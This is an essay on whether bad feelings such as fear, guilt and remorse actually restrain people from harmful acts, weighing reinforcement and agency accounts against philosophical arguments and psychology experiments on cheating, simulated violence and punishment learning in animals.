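# Do Fear and Remorse Restrain Harmful Action?

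## The dispute and the terms it turns on

When people explain why they do not harm others, they often say that they fear getting caught or that remorse would make their lives miserable. Whether such explanations are true matters in practice. If bad feelings hold people back, a person with less fear or remorse is more dangerous, other things equal, and making wrongdoers feel worse might protect their future victims. If the feelings only accompany decisions that people make for other reasons, neither conclusion follows.

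According to the reinforcement account, restraint is behaviour that past or expected bad feelings have shaped. Its proponents tend to ask what, other than fear of prison or remorse at having taken a life, stops a person from murdering someone he dislikes. The only alternative they see is the cold calculator of Hollywood films, who weighs the consequences of a killing and picks another course. Real people, they say, learn to feel good about whatever serves their goals and bad about whatever defeats them. In their view, even a practical-sounding reason, such as not wanting to lose years of one's life to prison, comes down to feeling bad.

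The other side rejects the question of what restrains people from harm. Someone who dislikes a neighbour is not usually already trying to murder him, so what needs explaining is why he would start. On this agency account, people act to achieve purposes, and feelings inform them without pushing them. A bad feeling is useful so far as it alerts a person to a conflict among the things he cares about, and the sensible response is to find the conflict and address it. Holders of this view regard the idea that feelings push and pull people like physical forces as a fairy tale in which nobody is an agent, while their opponents reply that agency itself is a fiction.

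A less dramatic position, which probably describes many people, is that feeling bad is one of several reasons they refrain from some acts. Such a person may even treat the feeling as an obstacle. If he is convinced that an unpleasant act would do more good than harm, he may look for ways to overcome his reluctance, such as committing himself in advance or having a drink first.

No experiment could decide between the two slogans about agency, because "feeling bad" covers several emotions that arise at different times and are about different things, and because both sides switch between claims about what the feelings cause and claims about what they are good for.

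### Fear, guilt and their relatives

An emotion is usually about something, its object. In *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing*, Zhao assumes, as philosophers commonly do, that an emotion represents its object as having a certain property. A person who feels fear takes something nearby to be a danger to him. The emotion is "fitting" if the object really has the property, so fear of a rattlesnake in the wild is fitting and fear of a toy snake is not. To feel fear, a person need not believe, on reflection, that the danger is real, as long as the object seems dangerous to him. Zhao's mother is afraid when she sees a snake on television, although she knows it cannot reach her, because an automatic process makes it seem dangerous despite what she knows.

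Guilt, in the sense that matters most for restraint, is a negative feeling about something one did, or is about to do, that one takes to be wrong. Many philosophers hold that guilt always contains this thought of wrongdoing, a view that Zhao calls the received account and argues against. His leading case is Darin Strauss, who at eighteen hit and killed a classmate when her bicycle swerved across two lanes in front of his car. The police found him not at fault, and he did not blame himself for her death, yet he felt guilty for decades. Another case is Elvis Presley, who believed that he had killed his stillborn twin by taking more than his share of nutrients in the womb. Each man believed that a death would not have happened but for him, but neither seems to have thought that he acted freely and could reasonably have foreseen the result, which are the two conditions for moral responsibility.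 Zhao proposes that guilt requires only the sense that a part of oneself is implicated in something bad.

The philosopher Paulina Sliwa defends the received account, at least for drivers. She argues that the moral obligation is not to kill, so a driver who kills a child has broken it, however innocently. Zhao replies that this defence does not cover Elvis, who was not doing anything in the womb and so could not have been doing wrong. Zhao seems to be right about how people use the word "guilt". But guilt of this wider kind has little bearing on whether a feeling can prevent the act it is about. Strauss never weighed hitting the cyclist, so there was no decision for guilt to influence. It could at most have changed how he drove afterwards.

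Remorse is guilt after the act, with concern for the person harmed and a wish to undo the harm. Regret is broader. It is the judgement that another choice would have turned out better, and it need not hurt. An investor can regret selling too early without feeling a pang or thinking that she wronged anybody. Bernard Williams used the name "agent-regret" for what a blameless truck driver feels after killing a child, and Zhao counts it as a kind of guilt. Shame is a negative feeling about oneself as a whole, while guilt is about a particular act. As Zhao notes, Williams thought that shame needs no idea of moral responsibility, which is partly why he found it more central to moral life than philosophers had supposed.

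The timing of the emotion also matters. A clerk is alone in an office with a colleague's open handbag and is thinking about taking the cash. If her stomach tightens at the thought, she has an anticipatory emotion, a feeling that occurs while she considers the act. If she thinks "I would feel terrible about this tomorrow", she has an anticipated emotion, which is a prediction of what she will feel later. She can make that prediction calmly. The two often occur together, but evidence about one does not automatically support an explanation of restraint that depends on the other.

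Remorse comes after an act, so it cannot prevent that act. People who say that remorse stops them from killing may mean that they expect to feel remorse and count it against killing, or that imagining the act already brings on some of the horror they would feel. Someone who has killed before may mean that the remorse he felt then changed him. These are three separate ways a feeling could prevent an act, and the evidence may be good for one and poor for another.

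### Reinforcement and punishment

The reinforcement account takes its terms from the study of learning, where they have exact meanings. Reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. It is positive when the behaviour brings something and negative when the behaviour removes or prevents something unpleasant. Punishment is a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows less frequent. Negative reinforcement strengthens behaviour, though people often use the term to mean punishment or any unpleasant feeling that drives someone's behaviour.

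Suppose the clerk reaches for the bag, feels a rush of dread, and pulls her hand back, and the dread fades. If the relief makes her more likely to pull back next time, it has negatively reinforced pulling back. If she instead takes the money, feels wretched for a week, and steals less often afterward because of that feeling, her remorse has punished stealing. But seeing her colleague may also bring the guilt back, and she may start eating lunch elsewhere to avoid it. Relief then reinforces avoiding the colleague, while she steals as often as before. Similarly, when one person tries to make another feel guilty and asks for too much, the other can learn to avoid the accuser.

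The learning terms refer to effects on frequency, so pain alone does not count as punishment. If the clerk suffers for a week and then steals as often as before, her remorse has not punished the theft in this sense. Philosophers use the word differently. Zhao notes that it is natural to think of the pain of guilt as a punishment that the wrongdoer inflicts on himself and deserves. Such pain may be deserved without changing what the person does next. An argument that moves from guilt as self-punishment to guilt as a deterrent therefore switches between two meanings of "punishment".

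### When a feeling restrains an act

A feeling restrains an act if the act would be more likely were the feeling weaker and all else the same. Writing B for everything else about the person and the situation, the condition is

P(act | feeling as it is, B) < P(act | weaker feeling, B).

This definition helps answer the agency side's frequent objection that feeling bad seems a hopeless way to change behaviour, because people constantly do things they feel bad about. They put off work, for example, feel bad about it, and put it off again.

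The reply is that the same reasoning would show that people do not avoid pain. People do many things that hurt, and nobody concludes from this that pain has no deterrent effect. The size of that effect depends on how much more often they would do those things if they did not hurt. Suppose that the clerk, on occasions like the one with the handbag, would steal 30% of the time without dread and steals 10% of the time with it. In a hundred such occasions, the dread prevents twenty thefts, and in the ten that still happen she feels dreadful and steals anyway. The dread has cut her stealing by two thirds, but an observer who looked only at those ten thefts would think it did nothing.

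The reply defeats the objection, but it does not show that bad feelings restrain anything. The ten thefts are equally compatible with a clerk who would steal 10% of the time with or without dread. Worse, if she feels dread every time she thinks of stealing, nobody ever observes the 30% rate at which she would steal without it, so we cannot measure the size of the effect from ordinary experience.

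Defenders of bad feelings appeal to common knowledge to argue that these feelings restrain people. Weakness of will seems odd, they say, because feeling bad usually works. One touch of a hot stove or one hammer blow to the thumb is enough to make someone careful, and mockery from friends or a teacher's disappointment often has a similar effect. On this view, people notice the cases where someone carries on regardless because such cases are unusual and involve conflicts between strong motives. This is partly right, since prevented acts leave little trace and failures of restraint are easy to remember. But a burn also teaches a fact. Someone who learned that the stove was hot without touching it would also keep his hand away, so the example does not show whether the pain or the information restrains people.

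The clause "all else the same" matters because fear of getting caught normally comes with a belief that capture is likely. If the clerk learns that the office camera is broken, both her fear and her belief change, and either could explain a rise in stealing. A more informative comparison lowers only her fear and leaves her estimate of the risk unchanged. If she then steals more, the fear was restraining her. The agency account predicts, roughly, that she will steal just as often, because the belief restrained her and the fear had no effect of its own.

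Can a feeling change while the belief stays the same? Zhao's examples suggest that the two can at least diverge. Besides his mother and the television snake, he describes a man who grew up in an Orthodox Jewish household and no longer believes eating pork is wrong, but may still feel guilty when he orders a Cuban sandwich. Eating pork still *seems* wrong to him, however, so something like the belief remains. Even a well-controlled experiment on guilt might therefore not show whether the unpleasantness restrains people or the accompanying appearance of wrongness does.

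The test can also miss restraint that does occur. Suppose guilt makes the clerk pull her hand back, but fear would have made her do so a second later had she felt no guilt. Weakening guilt alone then does not change how often she steals, so the test detects no restraint even though guilt stopped her. Zhao mentions the same problem for causal responsibility in general, noting that Oswald was responsible for Kennedy's death even if somebody else would have shot Kennedy had Oswald not done so. An experiment that weakens only one feeling and finds no change therefore does not show that the feeling never has an effect. The remedy is to weaken guilt and fear together as well as separately.

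The definition also does not assume that bad feelings always restrain harmful behaviour. Some people feel guilty about a habit, decide that it is just how they are, and treat their guilt as enough to excuse them from changing. These people might engage in the habit less if they felt less guilty.

The two opening questions about murder make different assumptions about how often a person would kill if he felt no fear or remorse. Asking what stops him assumes that he would kill fairly often, while asking what would start him assumes that he hardly ever would. If the rate without these feelings is close to zero, they can prevent almost no murders. That rate surely differs between people, and for one person it differs between murder and, for example, padding an expenses claim. Two people who answer the question about murder differently may both be describing themselves correctly.

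### Four claims that come apart

Much of the dispute consists of arguments that begin with one claim about bad feelings and end with another. Four of them need separating:

- **The causal claim:** the feeling causes restraint, in the sense just defined.
- **The value claim:** the feeling is worth having.
- **The aversion claim:** every preference against an act is an aversion, that is, a negative feeling towards the act with a tendency to avoid it.
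- **The absence claim:** an agent without the feeling would do harm.

The causal claim can be true while the value claim is false. If guilt keeps Zhao's lapsed believer from ordering his sandwich, it restrains him but protects nobody. Even when the act is harmful, the feeling itself causes suffering. Suppose each theft causes 50 units of suffering, the clerk would steal on thirty of 100 occasions without dread, and her suffering counts equally with her victims'. If she feels 4 units of dread per occasion and this prevents twenty thefts, the dread adds 400 units of suffering and prevents 1,000. A milder dread of 2 units per occasion that prevents only one theft adds 200 units and prevents 50, so it is worse than no dread. A terror of 20 units per occasion adds 2,000 units, more than the 1,500 it would prevent by stopping all thirty thefts. On this accounting, stronger guilt can be better than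 milder guilt, but guilt out of proportion to the harm causes more suffering than it prevents.

The sum leaves things out. Some harmful customs may survive only while enough people keep them up, so a small drop in numbers could do far more good than preventing the individual acts alone would. Remorse also hurts a decent person who has done wrong much more than it hurts a callous one. And as Zhao points out, an emotion can be fitting without being prudent or morally appropriate. Guilt, for example, can be an accurate response to what a person did and still help no one.

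A feeling can also be worth having without restraining anything. If remorse leads the clerk to return the money and apologise, it has done some good, even if she goes on to steal as often as before.

The aversion claim is about what preferences are, and it leaves open what the feeling does. Its defenders argue that settled preferences turn into gut reactions over time. Even if they are right and every preference against an act brings a bad feeling with it, the preference might still settle the choice by itself. Dulling the feeling would then leave behaviour unchanged, and the causal claim would be false. A single calm preference is enough to refute the aversion claim, but the causal claim could still be true. The clerk may prefer not to park in her colleague's space and feel nothing about it, yet dread may be what keeps her from reaching into the handbag.

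People most often confuse the causal claim with the absence claim. Without her dread, the clerk would steal 30% of the time. The dread restrains her, even though she would leave the bag alone 70% of the time without it. Conversely, a man set on revenge may attack his enemy whether or not he feels guilty. He would do harm without guilt, but guilt does not restrain him. Comparisons between people raise a similar problem. If people who never feel guilt do more harm than others, the reason may be that they also care less about other people, in which case giving them guilt without the concern might change very little.

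The aversion claim does not imply the absence claim either. If every preference against killing were a bad feeling, an agent incapable of bad feelings would have no preference against killing. But it would still need a reason to kill, and it might have a reason not to. For example, a hypothetical machine that pursued only paperclips could spare a person who might help make some.

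## Does preferring not to harm mean feeling bad about it?

Most people would rather not kill anyone, and most would feel dreadful if they did. Defenders of the reinforcement account treat these as a single fact. In their view, someone who prefers not to kill already feels bad about killing, and this feeling is what holds him back. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Preferences belong to System 2, the slow and deliberate kind of thinking.
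2. Over time, the conclusions of System 2 turn into reactions of System 1, the fast and automatic kind.
3. So anyone with a preference against something feels bad about it.
4. People who refrain from murder have a preference against murder.
5. So people who refrain from murder do so because of a bad feeling.

Defenders of the view that preferring not to harm means feeling bad about harming illustrate it with food. If someone prefers ice cream to spinach and gets spinach after being promised ice cream, she feels bad at once, without having to reason about it. The defenders consider this point trivial and think people dispute it only because it is being applied to murder.

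### From a preference to a feeling

Some preferences are gut reactions rather than the result of deliberation. *Preferences are confusing*, an essay about how poorly people know what they like, gives the example of a person who puts broccoli in her mouth and reacts well or badly to it before she has thought about it. This does little to weaken the argument. If anything, a gut reaction is more likely to be a feeling than a preference that someone has reasoned her way to.

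A diner who orders ice cream may feel bad when she is served spinach, but that feeling comes after she has ordered and come to expect something else. She need not have felt anything about spinach when she ordered, and a feeling can affect a choice only if it is present at the time. Some people would find the spinach funny instead, and people can cultivate that reaction. A preference is also only a ranking, and someone who would rather have £20 than £10 does not feel bad about £10.

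Even when a preference becomes automatic, it need not become an emotion. An experienced driver keeps well back from the lorry in front without deliberating and, on most days, without fear of hitting it. System 1 includes skills and habits as well as feelings, and it also determines which options come to mind. A man who decided long ago not to hurt people may never think of violence when a neighbour annoys him. His preference has then become automatic, as the defenders say it should, but he has no feeling about harming the neighbour.

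Preferences and aversions can also conflict. In an anecdote from *Preference vs Aversion*, a set of lecture notes on behavioural science, the psychologist Anthony Dickinson ate watermelon for the first time, drank red wine soon afterwards and was mildly ill. The next day he woke up thirsty and went back to the stall for more melon. His appetite faded only when he saw the slices, and when he managed a bite, he could not stand it. He had wanted the melon enough to go and get it, although he was apparently already averse to it. The notes cite an experiment by Balleine and Dickinson (1991) in which rats likewise continued to rank a sugar solution highly after becoming averse to it.

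These are cases of aversion without a matching preference, while the argument requires that there be no preference without a matching aversion. They still weaken the argument, because they suggest that a change in one does not automatically change the other. Dickinson's preference changed to match his aversion only when he encountered the melon again. A defender could reply that this is what "over time" means. But most people never kill anyone, so they never have the experience that would make the two match. They may develop an aversion from smaller harms, such as hitting another child and seeing her cry. But then seeing her cry causes the aversion, and they might have had it without any deliberate preference.

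Some opponents say they do not kill people they dislike because, if such killing were right, everyone would have to take great care never to be disliked, and that would be much nastier than letting disliked people live. The defenders answer that anyone who reasons this way feels bad about being murdered, and therefore abstains from murder because he feels bad. This last step of the argument also has a gap, because a person can dread his own murder and feel nothing about killing someone else.

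The defenders could say instead that a person's fear for his own life leads him to support a rule against killing, which he then keeps. That is possible, but it implies that he would be more willing to kill if he stopped fearing death, which seems unlikely to be true of many people. Patients who have accepted that they are dying, for example, do not usually become violent.

Defenders sometimes close all these gaps by broadening what counts as feeling bad. They describe it as the default human state of not achieving one's goals, and some see no difference between dread and a paperclip-making machine's expectation of fewer paperclips. By this definition, every preference against murder is a bad feeling, so their conclusion means only that people who refrain from murder prefer not to murder. Nobody on the other side denied that, and it gives no reason to think that someone whose guilt or fear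 faded would become more dangerous.

### Butler's reply to psychological hedonism

Philosophers had a version of this dispute long before the term "System 1" existed. Psychological hedonism is the view that each person's only ultimate aim is his own pleasure and freedom from pain. On this view, a man who spares his enemy does so to avoid remorse. Counterexamples rarely persuade hedonists, because they can find some satisfaction or relief behind any act, however generous.

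Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, gave the best-known reply in the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He argued that people could not get pleasure from the things they pursue unless they already wanted the things themselves. Someone who is delighted by a friend's success must have wanted the friend to succeed, so the delight cannot be all he wanted. The same reasoning applies to remorse. A man who expects to be miserable after killing must already object to the death, or to being a killer, because otherwise he would have nothing to be miserable about.

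The American philosopher Joel Feinberg restated this reply in his essay *Psychological Egoism*, using a story about Abraham Lincoln. In the story, Lincoln tells a fellow coach passenger that selfishness lies behind every good deed. They then pass a sow whose piglets are drowning in a bog, and Lincoln stops the coach and pulls the piglets out. When his companion asks where the selfishness was in that, Lincoln says that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them. Feinberg answers that Lincoln would not have lost his peace of mind unless he cared about the pigs. Feinberg also imagines a man who wants only to be happy and has no interest in nature, art, sport, work or other people, and it is hard to see how such a man could ever be happy.

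Butler and Feinberg make it very plausible that some concern for the victim, or for doing right, usually comes before the remorse. It is less clear that this concern is what restrains the person. Elliott Sober, in *Hedonism and Butler's Stone* (1992), objected that a person might want food only as a means to pleasure, even if he would get no pleasure from eating unless he wanted the food. Guilt can also outlast the concern that caused it, as it may for Zhao's lapsed believer when he orders pork. And a man may care too little about his enemy's life for that alone to stop him, but enough to expect some remorse. The concern and the expected remorse might then stop him together, even if neither would alone.

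### A pill that removes guilt

A thought experiment can tell these people apart. Suppose a man would gain from his rival's death and is certain that nobody would catch him. He can take a pill that removes all the guilt he would feel about the killing and changes nothing else about him. (The "murder pill" that philosophers sometimes offer to Gandhi is different, since it would make him *want* to kill.) If the man has been refraining only to avoid guilt, he will take the pill and kill his rival, because the pill removes his only reason not to.

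Let *g* be what he would gain from the killing, *r* the guilt he expects to feel, and *c* the weight he gives to his rival's life for its own sake, all in the same units. Without the pill, he refrains if

g < c + r.

With the pill, he refrains only if

g < c.

A man who refrains only to avoid guilt has c = 0, so he takes the pill and kills whenever he has anything to gain. Now suppose that c = 3, r = 4 and g = 5. He refrains without the pill, because 5 is less than 3 + 4, but kills if he takes it, because 5 is more than 3. This man does care about his rival, as Butler would insist, but not enough to refrain without the expected guilt. If c = 8, he refrains with or without the pill, so the guilt he expects doesn't affect what he does.

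Many people would presumably refuse the pill because the thought of being cheerful after killing a man appals them. If they refuse, avoiding guilt was not their only reason to refrain from killing. But a refusal does not prove that they care about the rival. Some people believe they would be worse people if they could kill or lose somebody without feeling bad, and they would refuse the pill even if they had no intention of hurting anyone. To set this complication aside, we can suppose that the man has already lost his capacity for guilt through no choice of his own, and only has to decide whether to kill.

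A more serious problem is that the pill removes only what he would feel later. He may already feel revulsion as he considers the killing. The test therefore addresses anticipated guilt but doesn't show whether a present aversion to the act itself is stopping him.

Someone has to press one of two buttons. Both make a rabbit disappear and erase the person's memory of the event, but only one causes the rabbit pain. He will feel the same afterwards whichever he presses, yet he presses the painless one. He may do so because he cares about the rabbit, or because, as he chooses, the thought of pressing the painful one feels worse than the thought of pressing the other.

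Offering him a stronger pill that also removed his present aversion would not help, because he would still feel the aversion while deciding whether to take it. We would have to dull the feeling first and then see what he did.

### Aversion to the act and aversion to its outcome

A present aversion to killing can be to the death or to the act itself. Miller and Cushman (2013) draw this distinction in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*. Someone averse to the outcome recoils from a person being hurt, no matter who does it, while someone averse to the action recoils from the stabbing movement even if the knife is rubber. They argue that earlier accounts of why people condemn harm concentrated on empathy with victims, and that aversion to actions also has a strong influence.

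An aversion to an action could arise through simple learning. The psychologist James Blair proposed in 1995 that a victim's distress is innately unpleasant to see. A child who repeatedly hits others and sees them cry comes to find hitting unpleasant too. The child needs empathy to acquire this aversion, but later the movement alone can trigger it.

In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) tested whether people are averse to violent actions that they know to be harmless. They divided 108 people into three groups. One group carried out five pretend acts of violence: hitting a research assistant's shin with a hammer (he wore a pipe under a false trouser leg), smashing a rubber hand in his sleeve with a rock, firing a replica handgun in his face, drawing a rubber knife across his throat, and smacking a realistic baby doll against a table. A second group watched someone else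 do these things. The third made similar but innocent movements, such as hammering an imaginary nail or cutting a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife. Before each action, an experimenter told the participants that it was pretend and would cause no harm, and they then spent a minute thinking about it.

The researchers measured total peripheral resistance, which is how much the blood vessels resist blood flow. It rises when the vessels narrow, and earlier research had linked such rises to negative stress. In the minute before an action, resistance averaged 75 units above its resting level among people about to perform the violence, 34 among those about to watch it, and 29 among those about to do something innocent. The difference was already there before the first action, when the averages were about 90, 31 and 30.

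Participants who had performed the violence and those who had watched it both reported more negative feeling afterwards than the innocent group, but they did not differ reliably from each other. Only the blood vessel measurements differed between performing and watching, so it is uncertain whether participants would have called the extra reaction feeling bad. They filled in the questionnaire once, after all five actions, so it may also have missed a brief feeling.

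Cushman and colleagues conclude that people have an aversion to harmful actions that goes beyond concern for the victim. They reason that someone who minds only the injury should mind it equally whether he causes it or watches it. But a person may find an imagined injury much worse if he imagines having inflicted it himself, which would produce the same result without any aversion to the movement itself. The comparison between doing and watching was also only just statistically significant, and the researchers excluded 33 people from the physiological analysis, mostly because of faulty equipment, mistakes or implausible readings.

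The experiment is still a problem for anyone who equates preferences with aversions. The participants knew that nobody would get hurt and that they could skip any action they liked, and only one of them declined to perform any. The others went ahead despite feeling an aversion that did not match their beliefs about the consequences. But refusing an experimenter is awkward, and a feeling too weak to overcome that awkwardness might still be enough to change what someone does in another situation.

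The bodily reaction was loosely related to what people said about killing. In a separate study of 108 people, the researchers measured vascular resistance while participants counted backwards in sevens, a standard way to cause stress that has nothing to do with morality. The participants then considered a lifeboat that would sink unless someone went overboard. Among the 51 people with usable data, those who had reacted more strongly to the counting rated pushing a person off as less acceptable (r = −0.31). This relation disappeared when they could answer only yes or no.

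In the experiment with the pretend violence, the correlation between the reaction and answers to five such dilemmas was about the same, −0.32, so the reaction accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation. But the groups' average answers did not differ, although one group had just been through five mock killings and injuries and another had been slicing cardboard. The correlation may simply mean that people who react strongly to stress also tend to disapprove of killing one person to save others.

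If people do have an aversion to violent movements, it protects some victims much better than others. Cushman and colleagues point out that signing a torture order, or pressing the button that releases a bomb, involves no movement that people have learned to associate with a victim's distress. Such acts may therefore trigger little aversion, although they do far more harm than a rubber knife. A minister of defence restrained only by action aversion would be very dangerous, even if his neighbours were fairly safe from him.

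### What people forecast and what they do

Another problem with inferring feelings from preferences is that a person may not have a single preference about an act. What people say they prefer can differ from what they choose, and either one can make them look better.

In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011) gave students at the University of Toronto fifteen tedious sums and promised them $5 if they got at least ten right. The experimenters told them that, because of a software glitch, pressing the space bar would show the answer. The students believed that nobody could tell whether they had pressed it. Other students saw the same sums and predicted, for each one, whether they would look at the answer in that situation. On average, they predicted that they would cheat on 4.82 of the fifteen problems, while the students who did the sums cheated on 0.96.

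The reinforcement account can explain this. Real temptation makes people uneasy and the unease holds them back, but people who only imagine the situation don't allow for it. To test a similar idea, the researchers told students that the sensors on their bodies had stopped recording, then kept recording. Students with a real chance to cheat sweated more often than forecasters did, and two measures of their heart activity also changed more. When the researchers adjusted for sweating and for how heart rate varied with breathing, the estimated gap between forecasting and acting fell from 5.59 problems to 1.34.

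This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The students who acted were doing arithmetic as well as resisting temptation, and a control group who did the same sums with no opportunity to cheat did not sweat reliably less often, although their heart measures did differ. When the analysis controlled for whether a student was acting or forecasting, neither bodily measure alone had a statistically significant link to cheating. Arousal also doesn't show which emotion the students felt. They may have felt guilty, or, because they were still attached to sensors, they may have been afraid that the experimenter would notice.

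The gap between forecast and behaviour is better supported than its explanation. A pilot study with a slightly different question had already found a gap of about the same relative size. According to a footnote in the 2011 paper, the gap remained significant when the researchers left out students with unusable recordings, but the figure printed there (F = 1.84) is too small for that and could be a misprint.

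*Perceptions of Affect Shape the Gap Between Moral Behaviors and Moral Forecasts*, a follow-up by Teper, Tullett and colleagues from the same laboratory, found the gap again. The researchers gave some forecasters false feedback suggesting that they were highly aroused, and their forecasts were closer to how people really behaved. They led other forecasters to blame their arousal on something irrelevant, and this group forecast more cheating. So people do seem to consult their feelings when they predict whether they will cheat. These experiments changed people's predictions, but they don't show whether the same feelings change how much people cheat.

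People sometimes behave worse than they expect. Teper acknowledged in the University of Toronto's *Are we more — or less — moral than we think?* (2011) that other researchers had found this. In a later example, *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) had people choose between money and another person's pain.

Each participant in the real version of the experiment received £20 and met a supposed fellow volunteer who was working with the researchers. In each of twenty rounds, the participant could spend up to £1 to weaken the other person's next electric shock. Paying the full £1 prevented the shock. At the end, the participant could multiply the remaining money by a random factor of up to ten, for a maximum of £200. Participants felt a mild sample shock beforehand, and after each choice they watched a recorded video of the other person's hand that they believed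 was live.

The twenty people who faced this choice kept an average of £12.52 of the £20, and all of them kept something. Another twenty-six people read a short description of the situation and said they would keep £1.53 on average. Only 7% said they would keep anything. Before the experiment, FeldmanHall and colleagues had asked 88 people what would happen, and 74% expected participants to keep less money when the shocks were real.

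But the two versions differed in more than whether the money and shocks were real. In the written version, people said, in effect, whether they would give up their £20 to spare the other person or keep it at his expense. In the real version, they could keep a few pence in each of twenty rounds, and anyone who did so even once counted as having kept money. The researchers also ran a version in which fifteen people met the other volunteer, felt the sample shock and went through all twenty rounds, but knew that both the money and the shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much as the people playing for real money, which suggests that such details of procedure explain most of the difference in results. With groups this small, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference, but not one as large as the gap between £12.52 and £1.53.

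Imaginary cash had much the same effect as real cash once people went through the choices one at a time, so the experiment does not show that real cash overpowers conscience. It also does not show that the participants were indifferent to the pain, since they gave up £7.48 on average, which would have been worth about £41 to them if every multiple from one to ten was equally likely. Some feeling may well have held them back from taking more. *Differential neural circuitry and self-interest in real vs hypothetical moral decisions* reports a brain-imaging experiment in which people made a similar choice between money and someone else's pain. Both their real and their hypothetical decisions engaged a network of brain regions associated with empathic concern, and the real ones also engaged the amygdala, which plays a part in emotion.

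People were more honest than they forecast in Toronto and less kind than they forecast in Cambridge, perhaps because forecasters imagine both the temptation and their reluctance at less than full strength. Let *T* be the strength of the temptation and *R* the strength of everything that counts against the act, feelings included. A person actually commits the act if *T* > *R*. When she forecasts, she feels only a fraction *a* of the temptation and a fraction *b* of the reluctance, so she predicts that she will commit it if *aT* > *bR*.

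In the arithmetic task, people can easily imagine getting five dollars for pressing a key, but they have trouble imagining the unease of pressing it. Suppose someone's temptation is T = 4 and her reluctance is R = 6, but she imagines 90% of the temptation and 50% of the reluctance. She compares 3.6 with 3 and predicts that she will cheat, but she does not. The written question about shocks biases predictions the other way. It makes the other person's pain prominent and the decent answer obvious, but conveys little of the temptation to keep a bit more money in each round. If T = 6 and R = 4, someone who imagines 40% of the temptation and 90% of the reluctance compares 2.4 with 3.6. She predicts that she will spare the other person, but she takes the money.

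Both teams say something similar, and both cite the economist George Loewenstein's work on how badly people in a calm state judge the effect of emotions on them. Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould add that the feelings a real situation arouses may sometimes undermine moral behaviour. But this explanation can fit either result, because anyone can choose the two fractions afterwards. The false feedback about arousal and the twenty imaginary rounds are more persuasive, because each made one side of the conflict more vivid and the forecasts moved as the explanation predicts. The experiments also differ in more mundane ways. The stakes were $5 in one and up to £200 in the other, only one had a victim, and people risk nothing by giving a noble answer on paper.

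Both experiments compared some people's forecasts with other people's behaviour, so they cannot show that any individual acted against her own stated preference. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) came closer to testing this in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. They asked people about hypothetical dilemmas in which harming one would save several, and gave the same people what looked like a real one. Five mice were about to receive an electric shock, and the participant could redirect it to a single mouse instead. The participants did not know that no mouse would be shocked. Their answers to the hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did. Replying to critics in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) calculated that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as weak as about 0.15.

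Hypothetical dilemmas usually ask what is morally acceptable. A person can answer that honestly and then do something else, so this result may reflect ordinary weakness or doubt more than bad forecasting. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets report that the answers did predict some of what people felt and thought when they faced the mice. For these participants, moral opinions were a better guide to how they felt about the choice than to what they chose.

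## The reinforcement account of fear and avoidance

Nobody is punishing the clerk when she leaves her colleague's handbag alone. If the reinforcement account is right, some earlier bad experience, or the prospect of a new one, must be changing what she does. Psychologists who studied animal learning worked out in detail how that could happen. The best-known proposal is the two-factor theory of the American psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer, who published one version in 1947 and another in 1960.

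### Fear and relief

In *Punishment* (1964), the psychologist Richard Solomon introduced the problem with two experiments on rats in a six-foot alley. In one, a gate opens, and five seconds later the floor gives the rat an electric shock unless it has already run to the box at the far end. The rat usually learns to run in time, which is active avoidance. In the other, a hungry rat has learned to run down the alley for food. The experimenter then removes the food and electrifies the alley and the far box, and the rat soon stays at the start. This is passive avoidance, because the rat has learned what not to do. If punishment explains why people refrain from theft or murder, their restraint is passive avoidance too.

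Mowrer's theory explains the running rat in four steps:

1. The gate opens shortly before each shock, so the sight of it opening comes to evoke fear. This is Pavlovian conditioning, in which one event comes to trigger a reaction because another event regularly follows it.
2. The frightened rat moves about and at some point runs to the far box.
3. Once it is there, its fear fades.
4. The relief reinforces running, so the rat runs sooner next time.

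The two factors are the learned fear and the reinforcement that relief provides. Mowrer explained punishment in the same way, except that the frightening cues come from the animal's own behaviour. Suppose a father slaps his son's hand whenever the boy reaches for a cake. Reaching for the plate comes to frighten the boy, even when his father is out of the room, and relief then reinforces drawing back, as it could when the clerk pulled her hand away from the bag.

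This would provide the feeling that the reinforcement account requires, one that comes before the act and stops it. It also explains why punishment works better when it depends on what the animal does. Church (1963) reviewed the experiments and concluded that a shock suppresses a response more when the response triggers the shock than when the shock comes regardless. A rat shocked for pressing a lever would become afraid of pressing it, whereas random shocks would make the rat afraid of the whole box.

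But an animal that noticed what caused the shocks would show the same difference, whether or not it was afraid. The psychologist James Dinsmoor offered a version of the theory without fear, in which the cues before a shock become aversive, anything that interrupts the punished act removes those cues, and their removal reinforces the interruption. Both versions imply that a punished animal takes up some other behaviour and that this behaviour is what reduces the punished act. Dunham (1971) wrote that, after a decade of intensive research, there was no direct evidence for either claim.

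There was better evidence that the effects of punishment last longer when the animal has another way to get what it wants. Solomon describes an experiment in which John Whiting and Mowrer rewarded rats for taking one route to food and then punished them for taking it. When the rats gave up that route, the experimenters opened a new one, and the rats never used the old route again. In many of the experiments where the effects of punishment soon wore off, the animal had to risk punishment or go hungry. A thief with no other income might be in the same position, although experiments on rats are weak evidence about thieves.

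Punishment can also backfire if fear causes the behaviour. According to Solomon, rats that had learned to run to avoid a shock often ran more at first when experimenters shocked them for running. Similarly, if a man lashes out because he fears others will hurt him, hurting him for it might make him lash out more.

### Dogs left alone with forbidden food

Solomon thought this kind of learning might help explain conscience. He gave a lecture at Vassar College called "Conscience and Resistance to Temptation in Dogs and Children", which the college's chronology lists under February 28, 1962. His laboratory had raised puppies, swatting them with a newspaper when they ate horsemeat and rewarding them when they ate pellets. The puppies ate the pellets eagerly. But if horsemeat was the only food available, he reported, they would starve to death without eating it.

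Solomon, Turner and Lessac (1968) tested how the timing of punishment matters. An experimenter hit some dogs as soon as they began to eat forbidden meat, others five seconds later, and others fifteen seconds later. Dogs in all three groups learned to leave the meat alone while the experimenter was present. The researchers then left the hungry dogs alone with the meat. Dogs hit immediately typically held out for days, while those hit after fifteen seconds typically gave in within minutes. The dogs with delayed punishment also showed more distress after giving in.

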